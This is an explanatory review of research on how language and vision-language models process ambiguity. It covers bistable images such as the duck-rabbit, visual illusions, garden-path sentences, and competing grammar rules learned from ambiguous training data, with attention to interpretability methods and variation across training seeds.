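Takatsuki and colleagues guarded against memorised answers by making new bistable images. An image generator produced drawings that look like a duck's head in one orientation and a rabbit's head after a quarter turn. GPT-5-nano then named the animal five times in each orientation, and the researchers kept a drawing only if at least four of the five answers were right in each. Fifty of 100 drawings passed. For each of these, the researchers also made a picture in the same style with a duck and a rabbit side by side, and pictures of each animal alone.

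They tested these drawings and a classic duck-rabbit on five models from the LLaVA family, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and repeated the main behavioural tests on four other models. The prompt was "List every animal in the image, each in one word," and they started each answer with "I see a".

All the models favoured the duck when the classic drawing was upright, but switched to the rabbit when it was rotated slightly. Depending on the model, the preference reversed at a clear angle for 37 to 44 of the 50 new drawings. The side-by-side pictures produced no reversal of this kind.

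Adding a red circle to the classic drawing also shifted the models' answers. In the LLaVA models, a circle near the rabbit's mouth favoured the rabbit and one near the duck's bill favoured the duck. People's eyes rest in roughly the same places when they see each animal. The effect was less consistent in the other four models. The LLaVA models all share one vision encoder, which red circles are known to guide, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent results would be.

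Verbal hints such as "It starts with 'r'" or "It's Easter" also worked, but only if the picture gave some support for the hinted animal. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the letter hints raised the probability of the intended animal to between 23% and 43% on the ambiguous drawings, but to between 3% and 5% on pictures that showed only the other animal. When the picture showed only a rabbit, the hint that the word started with "d" mostly led to deer, dog and donkey.

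To measure exclusivity, Takatsuki and colleagues calculated how much of the probability of the model's most likely continuations went to answers naming more than one animal. For the ambiguous drawings, this share was about 10% in LLaVA-1.5-7B, even at the angle where the duck and the rabbit were equally likely. For the side-by-side pictures it was at least 98%, so the opening "I see a" did not prevent the model from listing two animals.

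At that angle, the model's probabilities for the next word still cover both readings, yet nearly every complete answer names only one animal. With the classic drawing, the researchers also supplied the first animal themselves. Even when they chose the one the model did not favour, the answer usually ended without naming the other. The output therefore seems to settle on one reading when the first animal is named. This fits a network that weights both readings and keeps its later words consistent with the one it has started to report. However, this is only a weak test of joint consistency, because the researchers didn't ask a second question whose answer depends on the reading, such as which way the animal in the classic drawing is facing.

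One explanation for exclusivity is that the model treats the drawing as a single object with two possible identities. When asked how many objects were in the picture, all five LLaVA models answered "1" for the ambiguous drawings and "2" for the side-by-side pictures, with probabilities of about 0.9 or higher.

The Raven-Bear, a black and white design in which each animal forms the background of the other, gave a more informative result because the models disagreed about the count:

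| Model | Probability of counting one object | Share of answers naming both animals |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.18 | 51% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.35 | 43% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7B | 0.60 | 45% |
| Llama3-LLaVA-Next-8B | 0.84 | 0% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | 0.94 | 0% |

The models that were confident of one object never named both animals. Five related models is a small sample, and the pattern among the first three is uneven. But telling the models "There are two animals" also raised the share of answers that named several animals in the duck and rabbit drawings. That share rose to between 37% and 56% in the two LLaVA-1.5 models, though some of the other models hardly changed.

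### What happens between the picture and the word

A LLaVA model receives a picture as several hundred lists of activations, one for each small square patch. Takatsuki and colleagues decoded these lists inside the language model as if each were about to become a word. Some patches decoded to "bird" and others to "rabbit". When they set the activations for one animal's patches to zero, the probability of that animal's name fell almost to zero. The language model therefore used evidence for both readings. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the scores for both words rose from about layer 20 and competed until the final output.

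Rotating the drawing or adding a red circle changed the balance between bird patches and rabbit patches, and the model's answer broadly followed that balance, though this part of the evidence is correlational.

The researchers expected verbal hints to work by changing which image patches the model drew on. In a transformer, each position in the text has a query, a list of numbers that determines where attention takes information from. The researchers took a run with a useful hint and replaced its queries with those from a run with the useless hint "It starts with 'x'". If the useful hint worked by redirecting attention, this should have removed most of its effect, but it removed only about 3%.

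Replacing other activations layer by layer showed that information from the hint reached the final position mostly in layers 15 to 20. A hint such as "It's Easter" therefore seems to affect the model's choice between words much more than what it takes from the picture. By contrast, when someone is told about the rabbit and suddenly sees it, the hint changes how they see the picture.

To test the link with counting, the researchers copied single patches from a side-by-side picture into the model's run on an ambiguous drawing. A few patches made the model more likely both to count two objects and to continue its answer with "and". Most of these patches did not decode as "bird" or "rabbit". Counting and exclusivity therefore share some mechanisms, but this does not prove that the count causes the exclusivity. In Llama3-LLaVA-Next-8B, some patches changed the likelihood of "and" but had little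 effect on the count, so something else must also contribute to exclusivity.

### Where the model commits

In *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning*, Agate (2026) asks whether the choice between readings happens in the vision encoder or in the language model. LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B captioned each of 83 bistable images 40 times. For 38 images, the captions clearly favoured one reading. For each of ten others, at least 95% of the captions mentioned neither. The model described the Necker cube, for instance, as "a wireframe drawing of a cube".

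When Agate asked for a choice between two readings of each of those ten images, such as whether the cube was seen from above or below, the model always chose one. Its answers split at least 70 to 30 on seven images and nearly evenly on three Necker cubes. Agate takes this to show that information about the readings was available all along. But guessing would also give an even split on the cubes, and the habits of wording that Panagopoulou and colleagues found on blank pictures could explain some of the uneven splits.

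Repeated captions can also hide uncertainty. In *Visual Semantic Entropy*, Huy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that overconfident encodings of an ambiguous picture make sampled answers too similar. They recommend making small changes to the picture and measuring how much the answers vary.

Agate then trained a sparse autoencoder on the encoder layer that feeds LLaVA's language model. Agate used unambiguous pictures to select 15 features for each reading, such as 15 for ducks and 15 for rabbits. Both sets of features were active for 50 of the 69 bistable images in this part of the experiment, including all 12 duck-rabbits and 13 of 14 Necker cubes.

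Rabbit features counted as active if they exceeded their median level on pictures of ducks, which is a low bar. About half of ordinary duck pictures would meet it, so 50 out of 69 is less impressive. Well over half of the duck-rabbits and Necker cubes passed, but only 7 of 16 face and vase pictures did. Many of the images are also versions of the same few drawings, so they are not independent evidence.

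The steering experiment added the features for one reading to the encoder's activations and generated one caption per image at each of six strengths. Without steering, 11 of the 12 duck-rabbit captions mentioned a duck. With steering towards the rabbit, 2 captions mentioned a rabbit at the lowest strength and 4 at the highest. For seven drawings of the young or old woman, no strength in either direction produced a caption that specified the woman's age, though the captions began to mention a dramatic eyelash and a large hair ornament.

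Agate concludes that the encoder represents both readings and that the model commits to one later, in the language model. The image of the woman is weak evidence for this. The caption "a woman's face" doesn't necessarily mean the model left her age open, since people often describe a woman without mentioning her age. Steering while asking "Is she young or old?" would be a better test. The steering may also have failed because the selected features did not capture age well enough. Agate acknowledges that the work covers one model and one autoencoder and lacks a comparison with randomly chosen features. Without that comparison, it is hard to know how many captions would have changed after any disturbance of the same size.

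The conclusion is still plausible because other experiments, including those with shape and texture, support it. Takatsuki and colleagues found evidence for both animals deep inside the language model, and Panagopoulou and colleagues found that models with the same image training but different language models had different preferences. But "the language model commits" may suggest a more definite internal event than there is, since random sampling determines the answer at the angle where duck and rabbit are equally likely. Sentences with two possible structures also raise the question of whether a model holds both readings at once.

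Ma and colleagues (2026) tried a different intervention with AmbiBench, a set of 2,238 ambiguous images. By Agate's account, they strengthened certain attention components in a small model, InternVL3-2B, and raised its accuracy from 29% to 42%. Hugging Face's *AmbiBench Metadata* gives "duck; rabbit" as an example of a reference answer for a bistable image, so naming both animals can count as correct. Takatsuki and colleagues instead treat naming one as the human-like response. Both standards are reasonable, because a person sees one animal at a time but can learn to name both.

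### Larger models

The models whose internals researchers have studied in this way are small and open-weight, and most are several years old. There is little published evidence on how the strongest current models handle bistable images. *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?* reports that newer and larger models are better at handling ambiguous inputs in general, but still tend to answer confidently because they follow the instruction to answer.

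The closest evidence on stronger models concerns stable illusions. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 (both since superseded), on 27 illusions of size, colour and orientation. A typical original shows two equal lines that look unequal, and the altered version makes them actually unequal. The researchers asked whether the two things were the same and, separately, whether they were different, and counted a picture as correct only if both answers were right.

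GPT-5 scored 91.7% on the originals and 4.5% on the altered versions. When the researchers removed the surrounding shapes that cause the illusion, its score still fell from 96.6% on the originals to 52.2% on the altered versions. Some of the differences were therefore hard for GPT-5 to detect even without those shapes, but its score fell about twice as much when the picture looked like a famous illusion.

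Across all picture types, GPT-5 gave opposite answers to opposite questions 92% of the time, but both answers were right only 61% of the time. A model can therefore pass a test of joint consistency with memorised answers, so the test needs unfamiliar pictures as well as linked questions.

An instruction to ignore prior knowledge and judge only by the image nearly reversed the results. Sun and colleagues report that GPT-5's score on the size illusions fell from 98% to 14% for the originals and rose from 2% to 66% for the altered versions. A person who judged by appearance would also call the equal lines unequal, so the low score on the originals does not by itself show poor vision. With the same instruction, GPT-5 was right about every pair of equal shapes when the surrounding shapes were removed, so it had not simply switched to answering "different" every time.

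## Sentences that mislead the reader until late

Unlike the duck-rabbit, which stays ambiguous however long someone looks at it, a garden-path sentence is ambiguous only for a while. It leads the reader towards one reading, and then a later word rules that reading out. In "The old man the boat", most people take "the old man" to be a person, and then the second "the" makes no sense. The sentence is grammatical if "man" is a verb, and it means that old people crew the boat. Researchers can therefore test whether a network represents both readings while both are possible, and what happens to the wrong one after it is ruled out.

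Most experiments use three types of sentence. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, give similar examples of each:

| Sentence | First reading | Correct reading | What would prevent the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the girl attacked the lamb remained calm | She attacked the lamb | She attacked, and the lamb remained calm | a comma after "attacked" |
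| The girl found the lamb remained calm | She found the lamb | She found that the lamb remained calm | "that" after "found" |
| The girl fed the lamb remained calm | She gave the lamb food | Someone fed her lamb, and she remained calm | "who was" after "girl" |

In all three, "remained" is the disambiguating word. People slow down there and on the next few words.

### Surprisal and the number of open parses

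Psycholinguists often measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability given the words before it:

surprisal(*w*) = −log₂ *P*(*w* | preceding words).

Suppose a model gives "remained" a probability of 1/8 after "The girl who was fed the lamb". The word's surprisal is then 3 bits. If removing "who was" lowers the probability to 1/128, the surprisal rises to 7 bits. These probabilities are invented, but the 4-bit gap is realistic. Timkey and colleagues cite a gap of about that size for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, over the disambiguating word and the two words after it.

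According to surprisal theory, reading time rises in proportion to surprisal. On ordinary sentences, each extra bit of GPT-2's surprisal goes with roughly 2 milliseconds of extra reading time, so 4 extra bits should add about 8 milliseconds. In an experiment with 2,000 people, sentences that mislead the reader until late slowed reading by more than 300 milliseconds. At the same rate, a slowdown that large would require about 150 extra bits.

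One possible explanation is that language models keep open more parses (analyses of a sentence's grammatical structure) than people do. If a model gives the correct parse a weight of only 5%, and "remained" has a probability of 0.2 under that parse, the word's overall probability is at least 0.01. Its surprisal is then at most 6.6 bits, a limit that doesn't apply to a reader who has dropped the correct parse.

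Timkey and colleagues used recurrent neural network grammars, which build explicit parses as they predict words, because researchers can't directly set the number of parses in a model like GPT-2. After each word, the program kept only the *k* most probable parses and averaged their predictions for the next word, weighted by the probability of each parse. They tried twelve values of *k*, from 1 to 1,000, in 20 networks. In a further condition, the "forced garden path", they removed every parse that fitted the correct reading.

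Limiting the parses made the disambiguating word more surprising. The effect was largest with two to ten parses. With only one, the parses were so poor that the word was about equally surprising in the ambiguous and the clear versions. Even when the networks were forced into the misleading parse, they predicted slowdowns that were far too small, because they gave the word too much probability under that parse, which makes it ungrammatical. On ordinary sentences, keeping more parses matched people's reading times better. Timkey and colleagues conclude that the number of open parses cannot explain the gap, and that people probably do extra work to reanalyse the sentence.

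Some other language model could still close the gap between predicted and human reading times. In *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026) trained existing models further on garden-path sentences to bring their predicted reading times closer to people's. The resulting model's surprisal could explain reading times on both garden-path sentences and ordinary text. This shows that such a model can exist, but because it was fitted to human slowdowns, it is weak evidence about what causes them.

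Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026), in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, instead measure how much each word changes the probabilities of the possible parses. In "The old man the boat", the second "the" should move probability from parses in which "man" is a noun to parses in which it is a verb. If *q* is the distribution over parses before the word and *p* the distribution after it, then

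surprisal(*w*) = *D*(*p* ‖ *q*) + the average, over *p*, of −log *P*(*w* | parse and preceding words),

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the word changes nothing. The second term covers words that are odd but leave the structure alone, such as "table" in "The dog chased the table".

Zhou and colleagues used a family of measures related to *D* that reproduced the human order of difficulty, in which sentences that lack "that" are easiest and those that lack "who was" are hardest. Word surprisal predicted equal difficulty for the easiest and hardest types. However, the new measures also underpredicted the slowdowns, and they did no better than the alternatives at explaining why some sentences of a given type are harder than others.

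### Looking for both readings inside a model

Comparisons with human reading times don't show how many interpretations of a sentence an ordinary language model represents. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) looked for these interpretations in the activations of two models, the very small Pythia-70m and the larger Gemma-2-2b.

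Hanna and Mueller stopped each sentence before the disambiguating word, as in "After the politician signed the bill". A comma can follow if the bill is the object of "signed", and "was" can follow if it is the subject of the next clause. They also tested versions that replaced "signed" with "rejected", which requires an object, or "arrived", which cannot take one. Pythia's probabilities for the comma and "was" shifted in the right direction each time. On the ambiguous fragments, Pythia favoured the object reading where a comma was missing and the subject reading where "that" was missing. They dropped the third type of sentence from the later analyses because neither of their chosen continuations was likely.

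Next, they used sparse autoencoders to find the features behind these preferences. For each feature, they estimated how much setting it to zero would change the difference between the two continuations' probabilities. Testing every feature separately would have been slow, so they multiplied each feature's activation by the average slope of that difference as the activation rises from zero to its actual value. This identified 65 important features in Pythia for the missing-comma fragments and 155 for the missing-"that" fragments. They labelled these by hand, using the texts on which each was most active.

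The features responded to a mixture of grammar and superficial cues. Most of those in the early layers detected single words. One was active only on "the" and affected the prediction, even though "the" is no evidence for either reading. Many later features detected subjects, objects or the ends of clauses. Others had no clear meaning.

To test whether the model represents both readings, Hanna and Mueller measured how active the interpretable later features were on the ambiguous fragments. The average activation ranged from 0.27 to 0.41 for features supporting either reading, and more than half the features in each group were active. Sparse features are inactive on most text, so they conclude that the model represents both readings at once. Only one group could have been active on some fragments, which the averages would not show, but since both shares exceed half, both groups must have been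 active together on at least some fragments. A comparison with fragments whose verb allows only one reading would help, but these figures cover only ambiguous fragments.

In a second method, the researchers trained a probe, here a small neural network, to read the grammatical relation between the verb and the noun from Pythia's activations. The probe gave both readings of the ambiguous fragments a moderate probability. But it also gave some probability to the impossible reading of most unambiguous fragments, so part of Pythia's apparent uncertainty may come from the probe.

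The interventions are better evidence. At the final noun of the missing-comma fragments, Hanna and Mueller set the subject features to a high value and the object features to zero. They also switched the end-of-clause features on at the verb and off at the noun. This reversed Pythia's preference, but changing the same number of random features had no effect. The opposite intervention reversed the preference on missing-"that" fragments, and both results held on nearly 8,000 more sentences of each type.

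In Gemma, the intervention on fragments missing "that" reduced the probability of "was" to almost zero but raised the probability of a full stop only to 0.4%. It therefore suppressed the subject reading more clearly than it established the object reading.

The selected features are also only part of the mechanism. Hanna and Mueller switched off Pythia's other features beyond the earliest layers and measured how much of the model's preference remained. A complete account would give 100%, but they got 20% for one type of fragment and 348% for the other. They probably got the second figure because they missed many features supporting the object reading.

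### A different picture from the same activations

The choice of feature method matters too. A standard sparse autoencoder encodes the activations at each word separately. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) argues that this suits language badly, because much of the activation at one word is predictable from the words before it. The paper's alternative splits each activation into a part predictable from earlier activations and a part that is new.

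The researchers applied both methods to Gemma-2-2b and grouped the words of garden-path sentences by the similarity of their codes, the lists of feature values that each method produces. For "The old man the boat", the standard codes suggested the misleading parse, whereas the predictable codes linked "man" to "the boat", as the correct parse does. They then compared 50 garden-path sentences with 50 clearer versions, such as "The sailors man the boat". The similarity between the verb and its subject differed sharply between the two versions with standard codes but hardly changed with predictable codes.

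Lubana and colleagues take this as a sign that the predictable part captures the correct structure, but the result could have other explanations. Gemma processes text from left to right, so its activations at "man" don't depend on the words that follow. The link to "the boat" must therefore come from the codes of the later words. The method builds those codes partly from earlier words, which could make them resemble "man" regardless of grammar. Similar values for garden-path and clear sentences could also mean that the code doesn't reflect the difference in structure. The researchers did not test whether changing the codes for these sentences would change Gemma's output.

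This makes Hanna and Mueller's activation figures harder to interpret. The average activity of subject and object features doesn't measure how much weight the model gives each reading, and a reading that seems absent from standard codes may still be present in the activations. But this doesn't refute their work, because although they also used standard sparse autoencoders, they chose features by their effect on the prediction and then intervened on them.

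### After the sentence is resolved

People often retain part of the wrong reading. After reading "The boy fed the chicken smiled", many say yes when asked whether the boy fed the chicken, although the sentence says that someone fed him the chicken. Hanna and Mueller asked the models similar questions to find out whether they repair their earlier parse or reanalyse the sentence. A model that repairs its parse would rely on the subject and object features it had already computed, while one that reanalyses the sentence would ignore them and start again from more basic features, such as those for words.

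Pythia scored 50%, no better than chance. Gemma answered 83% of the missing-"that" questions and 71% of the missing-comma questions correctly, but it appeared to do neither repair nor reanalysis. The features important for answering overlapped with those important for predicting the next word by 0% for one type and 0.2% for the other, and changing the next-word features had little effect on the answers. The features that most influenced the answers were unrelated to grammar. Many promoted "yes" or "no", and those for "yes" were often active on phrases such as "Certainly".

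This is close to a test of coherence over time, because the next word and the later answer both depend on who did what in the same sentence. In Gemma, the two do not seem to come from a shared representation of that sentence. But the features selected for predicting the next word accounted for only 7% and 23% of Gemma's preference on the two types, so a shared mechanism could be among the features the researchers left out.

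Ding (2026) found in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* that a model's initial parse of a misleading sentence affects what it writes next. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", a model computes its activations at "the deer" before it reaches "ran", and it never revises them. Ding followed such sentences with the start of an unrelated one, "While the nurse washed", and measured whether the model favoured "washed the baby,", where the baby is the object, or "washed, the baby", where the baby starts a new clause.

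A model might favour the first version only because the earlier sentence also lacked a comma. To control for this and for the choice of verb, Ding also used versions with a comma and versions with verbs such as "slept", which cannot take an object. With these controls, a garden-path sentence still roughly doubled the odds of the object reading in the next sentence, on average across 22 models with up to 70 billion parameters. This effect was about three-quarters as large as that of a sentence in which the man actually hunts the deer.

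Ding then replaced the activations at "the deer" with those from the version with a comma, where the deer is clearly a subject. This left about 37% of the effect across nine models, and almost none in the two largest. Replacing the activations at "ran into the woods" left the effect largely intact. The wrong reading therefore remains in the activations at the noun, where it can still affect how the model processes later text.

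The activations after the noun carry the corrected structure and have the opposite effect, making a later garden-path sentence less surprising. The effect also appeared in the text that some models generated, where up to 29% of continuations were garden-path sentences without a comma. These models do not drop the wrong reading at any single point, since both readings remain available at different places in the text.

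Ding's models also answered yes to "Did the man hunt the deer?" more often after the ambiguous sentence than after the version with a comma. But the sentences that led to more of these mistakes did not affect later writing more strongly, so a correct answer about the deer is poor evidence that the wrong reading has stopped influencing the model.

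## Grammar rules that agree in training and disagree in the test

A garden-path sentence is ambiguous for a few words. Other grammar experiments use clear sentences, and the ambiguity is instead in the training data, as it was with the pictures of stars and moons. The usual task is to turn English statements into yes/no questions.

### The first auxiliary or the main one

An auxiliary is a helping verb, such as "can" or "does". English speakers form a yes/no question by moving an auxiliary to the front, so "The girl can swim" becomes "Can the girl swim?" If a sentence has two auxiliaries, a learner needs a rule for choosing between them. The linear rule moves whichever comes first. The hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause, so this rule depends on how the words group into phrases and clauses.

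| | Relative clause after the object | Relative clause after the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | The girl can see the boys who will sing | The girl who will sing can see the boys |
| Linear rule | Can the girl see the boys who will sing? | Will the girl who sing can see the boys? |
| Hierarchical rule | Can the girl see the boys who will sing? | Can the girl who will sing see the boys? |

Someone who has only seen questions like those in the first column can't tell which rule is right. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that people must have an inborn preference for the hierarchical rule, because all children learn it even though they rarely hear questions of the second kind.

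In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020), McCoy, Frank and Linzen tested neural networks for such a preference. They generated sentences from a 75-word vocabulary, with forms of "do" as the auxiliaries. The networks learned to copy a statement or turn it into a question, depending on a marker at the end. Every question in the training data fitted both rules. Statements with a relative clause after the subject appeared in training only to be copied, never to be turned into questions.

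In the test, the networks had to produce those questions and were scored on the first word. Most networks began over 98% of their answers with one of the sentence's two auxiliaries, so a score near 100% means that a network follows the hierarchical rule and a score near 0% means it follows the linear rule.

*Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) also uses the same design for turning active sentences into passive ones, where a network may learn to move either the object or the second noun to the front.

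### From recurrent networks to transformers

McCoy and colleagues tested recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, and trained each design 100 times. Details with no obvious connection to grammar affected which rule the networks learned. With the same type of attention, the median score was 78% for one common design, the GRU, and 5% for another, the LSTM. A GRU keeps its internal values within a fixed range, which may make it harder for the network to count words and so to track which auxiliary came first. When the researchers limited the LSTM's values in the same way, its score rose to 43%.

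The random seed also mattered, with one design's scores ranging from 17% to 90% across seeds. On both question formation and a second task, changing verbs from past to present, only networks given each sentence's correct parse tree consistently followed the hierarchical rule. McCoy and colleagues concluded that networks might need built-in syntactic structure to generalise as people do.

Later work with transformers weakened that conclusion. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) pointed out that earlier experiments had stopped training once accuracy on ordinary test sentences levelled off. Their own training continued for much longer. On tasks where earlier transformers had scored below 20%, the average rose to 80%, although very shallow and very deep networks rarely succeeded.

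The training objective also matters. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) found that transformers trained to predict every word, in both the statement and the question, averaged about 75% on question formation. Most other objectives gave much lower scores. Predicting every word means predicting whole sentences, and Ahuja and colleagues argue that a hierarchical grammar is the simpler explanation of whole sentences, although the linear rule looks simpler if the only problem is choosing one auxiliary.

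### The same ambiguity in ordinary data

Training data can be ambiguous by accident. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In MNLI, a standard training set, some pairs have a second sentence that uses only words from the first. The paper reported that the second sentence followed from the first in 2,158 of these pairs and did not in 261. A network could therefore do well by answering "yes" whenever the second sentence added no new words.

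The HANS test set has 30,000 sentence pairs aimed at this shortcut and two narrower ones. Under the second shortcut, any unbroken stretch of the first sentence counts as implied by it, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would imply that the actor danced. Under the third, any complete clause in the first sentence counts as implied, even one that follows "if". Each shortcut gives the right answer on only half of its pairs.

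The four models in the experiment were almost always right where the shortcuts worked. Where the shortcuts failed, accuracy was mostly below 10%, although guessing would give 50%. BERT, then one of the best language models, scored 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

One BERT model's score on the swapped pairs does not reliably predict another's. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, varying only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test pairs, but their scores on the swapped pairs ranged from 0% to 66%.

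*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up finding that, among these 100 copies, those that relied on word overlap and those that used syntax ended up in separate regions of the space of possible weights. Training seems to have led to one of two kinds of solution, depending on the random choices.

### Training sentences that favour each rule

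Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, investigated what makes a transformer learn the hierarchical rule when the questions in its training data fit both rules. They left the questions unchanged and varied the statements in the copying task. In a centre-embedded statement, a relative clause interrupts the main clause ("The girl who will sing can see the boys"). In a right-branching statement, the relative clause comes at the end ("The girl can see the boys who will sing"). They trained on each version of the training data with 50 random seeds.

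None of the 50 runs learned the hierarchical rule when the training data had no centre-embedded statements, but most did when all the statements were centre-embedded. Qin and colleagues' explanation is that in a right-branching sentence, the verb is close to its subject, so a network can predict it from nearby words. To predict the main verb in a centre-embedded sentence, the network has to connect it to a subject on the other side of a clause that has its own verb.

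The preference for the hierarchical rule therefore comes partly from the training data, not only from the network's design. The question examples fit both rules, but the statements that the network only has to copy push it towards the hierarchical one.

Small changes to the mixture had large effects. Replacing 1% of the centre-embedded statements with right-branching ones made the networks much less likely to learn the hierarchical rule. With 99% right-branching statements, they reliably learned the linear rule. But without the last 1% of centre-embedded statements, the networks learned neither rule, and the score rose from 0% to about 25%, which is what guessing among the four forms of "do" would give.

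Qin and colleagues also followed each run over time. Accuracy on ordinary questions was steady in every run, but in some runs accuracy on the conflict sentences kept swinging up and down. They measured this by testing the network every 2,000 training steps and averaging the size of the changes:

total variation = (1/*T*) Σ |*A*ₜ − *A*ₜ₋₁|,

where *A*ₜ is the accuracy at test *t* and *T* is the number of tests. A run that stays at 100% has a total variation of zero, and one that alternates between 0% and 100% has the maximum.

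In all the mixtures, the stable runs ended at either 100% or 0%. The unstable ones ended in between, and the more a run had fluctuated, the less consistently it applied either rule. The runs therefore form a horseshoe on a graph of final accuracy against instability. A run could in principle hold steady at 60%, so the measure itself doesn't guarantee this shape. Balanced mixtures produced more unstable runs, which suggests that the two types of statement pull the network towards different rules.

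However, a network can train stably without learning a general rule. When the copied statements used fewer than five different sentence structures, training was stable but the networks didn't consistently follow either rule. They applied the hierarchical rule to structures they had seen in the copying task, but networks that had seen only one structure did no better than chance on very different ones. With 5 to 20 structures, training became unstable, and with 50 or more, the networks usually settled on one rule.

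### What an average of 50% can hide

Ten training runs that average 50% on the conflict sentences could be any of these groups:

| Ten runs | Score of each run | Two answers from one run follow the same rule | Two runs agree on the same sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five always use the hierarchical rule and five the linear rule | 100% or 0% | always | 44% of the time |
| All ten choose a rule at random for each sentence | about 50% | half the time | half the time |
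| All ten use the hierarchical rule for the same half of the sentences and the linear rule for the rest | 50% | half the time | always |

Each network in the first group is perfectly consistent, but someone who saw only the average might call the group incoherent. They might also wrongly conclude that the second group had half-learned the grammar. Individual scores distinguish the first group from the second, but separating the second from the third requires looking at which sentences each network gets right.

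In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) found something close to the first two patterns in real networks. They trained transformers on question formation, with 80 seeds for each setting. When 90% of the copied statements were centre-embedded, the scores of three-layer networks formed a single peak around 70%, and few reached 100%. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0%. Each larger network was more consistent, but the larger networks differed more from one another. Zhao and colleagues think the three-layer networks lacked the capacity to learn either rule properly.

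The two peaks also appeared when the researchers measured the probability of the correct answer instead of marking each answer right or wrong, so they were not an artefact of the marking. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single peak. Some runs learned the linear rule even when all the copied statements were centre-embedded.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of parentheses. The training data fitted both a counting rule (equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses) and a nesting rule (every parenthesis properly matched). When tested on strings where these rules disagreed, a group of one-layer networks rejected every string that began with a closing parenthesis. About 55% of the test strings began that way, so these networks scored about 55%, which looks like guessing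 even though they were following a simple rule.

These networks could not have been using that rule on ordinary strings, because it would have given many wrong answers. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs. A conflict test can therefore trigger behaviour that does not contribute to a network's success on ordinary strings.

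### Whether the hierarchical rule requires a tree

A network can score perfectly on question formation without representing the sentence as a tree. In the artificial grammar, the subject has at most one relative clause, so a network could get every test question right with a simpler rule: "if 'who' or 'that' comes before the first auxiliary, move the second one". This rule would fail on sentences with nested clauses. In "The girl who can see the boys who will sing does smile", it would move "will" instead of the main auxiliary, "does", which comes third.

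For each sentence, Murty and colleagues found the tree-shaped computation that best approximated the network's internal computation, and measured how good the approximation was. Networks of the depth that did best on the conflict sentences were also the most tree-like. But even the networks that failed the test had trees close to the correct ones, so a network can organise a sentence roughly as a tree and still move the wrong auxiliary.

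Ahuja and colleagues found both rules inside the same network by switching off selected attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention within each layer, and leaving all other weights unchanged. Early in training, one network scored 30% on the conflict sentences. It scored 100% with only one subset of its heads active and 0% with only another. The researchers could still find both subsets late in training, when the whole network mostly followed the hierarchical rule.

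Such a search might assemble a rule from parts that the intact network uses differently. The best evidence against this is a comparison with networks whose training data included 10,000 questions that fit only the hierarchical rule. Ahuja and colleagues tried 128 settings of the search on these networks and never found a subset that followed the linear rule. Ambiguous training data therefore seem to leave a network with both rules, even if its answers suggest that it has only one.

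Li and colleagues, who ran the parentheses experiment, also studied 79 question-forming transformers that differed almost only in their seeds. In 59 of them, at least one head in the first three layers attended strongly to the main auxiliary just before the question began. By their figures, about 45 of these 59 networks mostly followed the hierarchical rule on conflict sentences, compared with about 8 of the 20 without such a head. The head helps predict which rule a network will follow, but ablating it changed the score by less than one percentage point, so the network doesn't depend on it.

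The researchers call these "Main Auxiliary-Detecting" heads, but they identified them on ordinary questions, where the main auxiliary is always also the first. The name "first-auxiliary detecting" would fit that evidence equally well. The same problem arises with the "doctor" unit that might stand for "male". Only the heads' behaviour on conflict sentences could show what they detect.

### Larger models

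The transformers in these question experiments have roughly 20 million parameters. Mueller, Webson and colleagues gave a similar test to much larger models in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023), including GPT-4, Llama 2 and the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, all since superseded. They put up to eight ambiguous examples in the prompt, without training the models, and then asked them to form a question for which the rules give different results.

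Most of the models did well on ordinary sentences, but their scores on the conflict sentences varied widely, and size did not explain the differences. CodeLlama, with 34 billion parameters and extra training on program code, did better on question formation than Llama 2 with 70 billion. Having the models describe a sentence's structure before answering tended to improve their answers on ordinary sentences but not on conflict sentences.

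This test differs from the one for small networks because large models have already been trained on enormous amounts of English, including questions that only the hierarchical rule explains. They can therefore succeed by using what they learned before the test. Their failures are more informative, because they suggest that a model may have been trained on many examples of the correct rule and still not apply it when the examples in the prompt also fit a simpler one.

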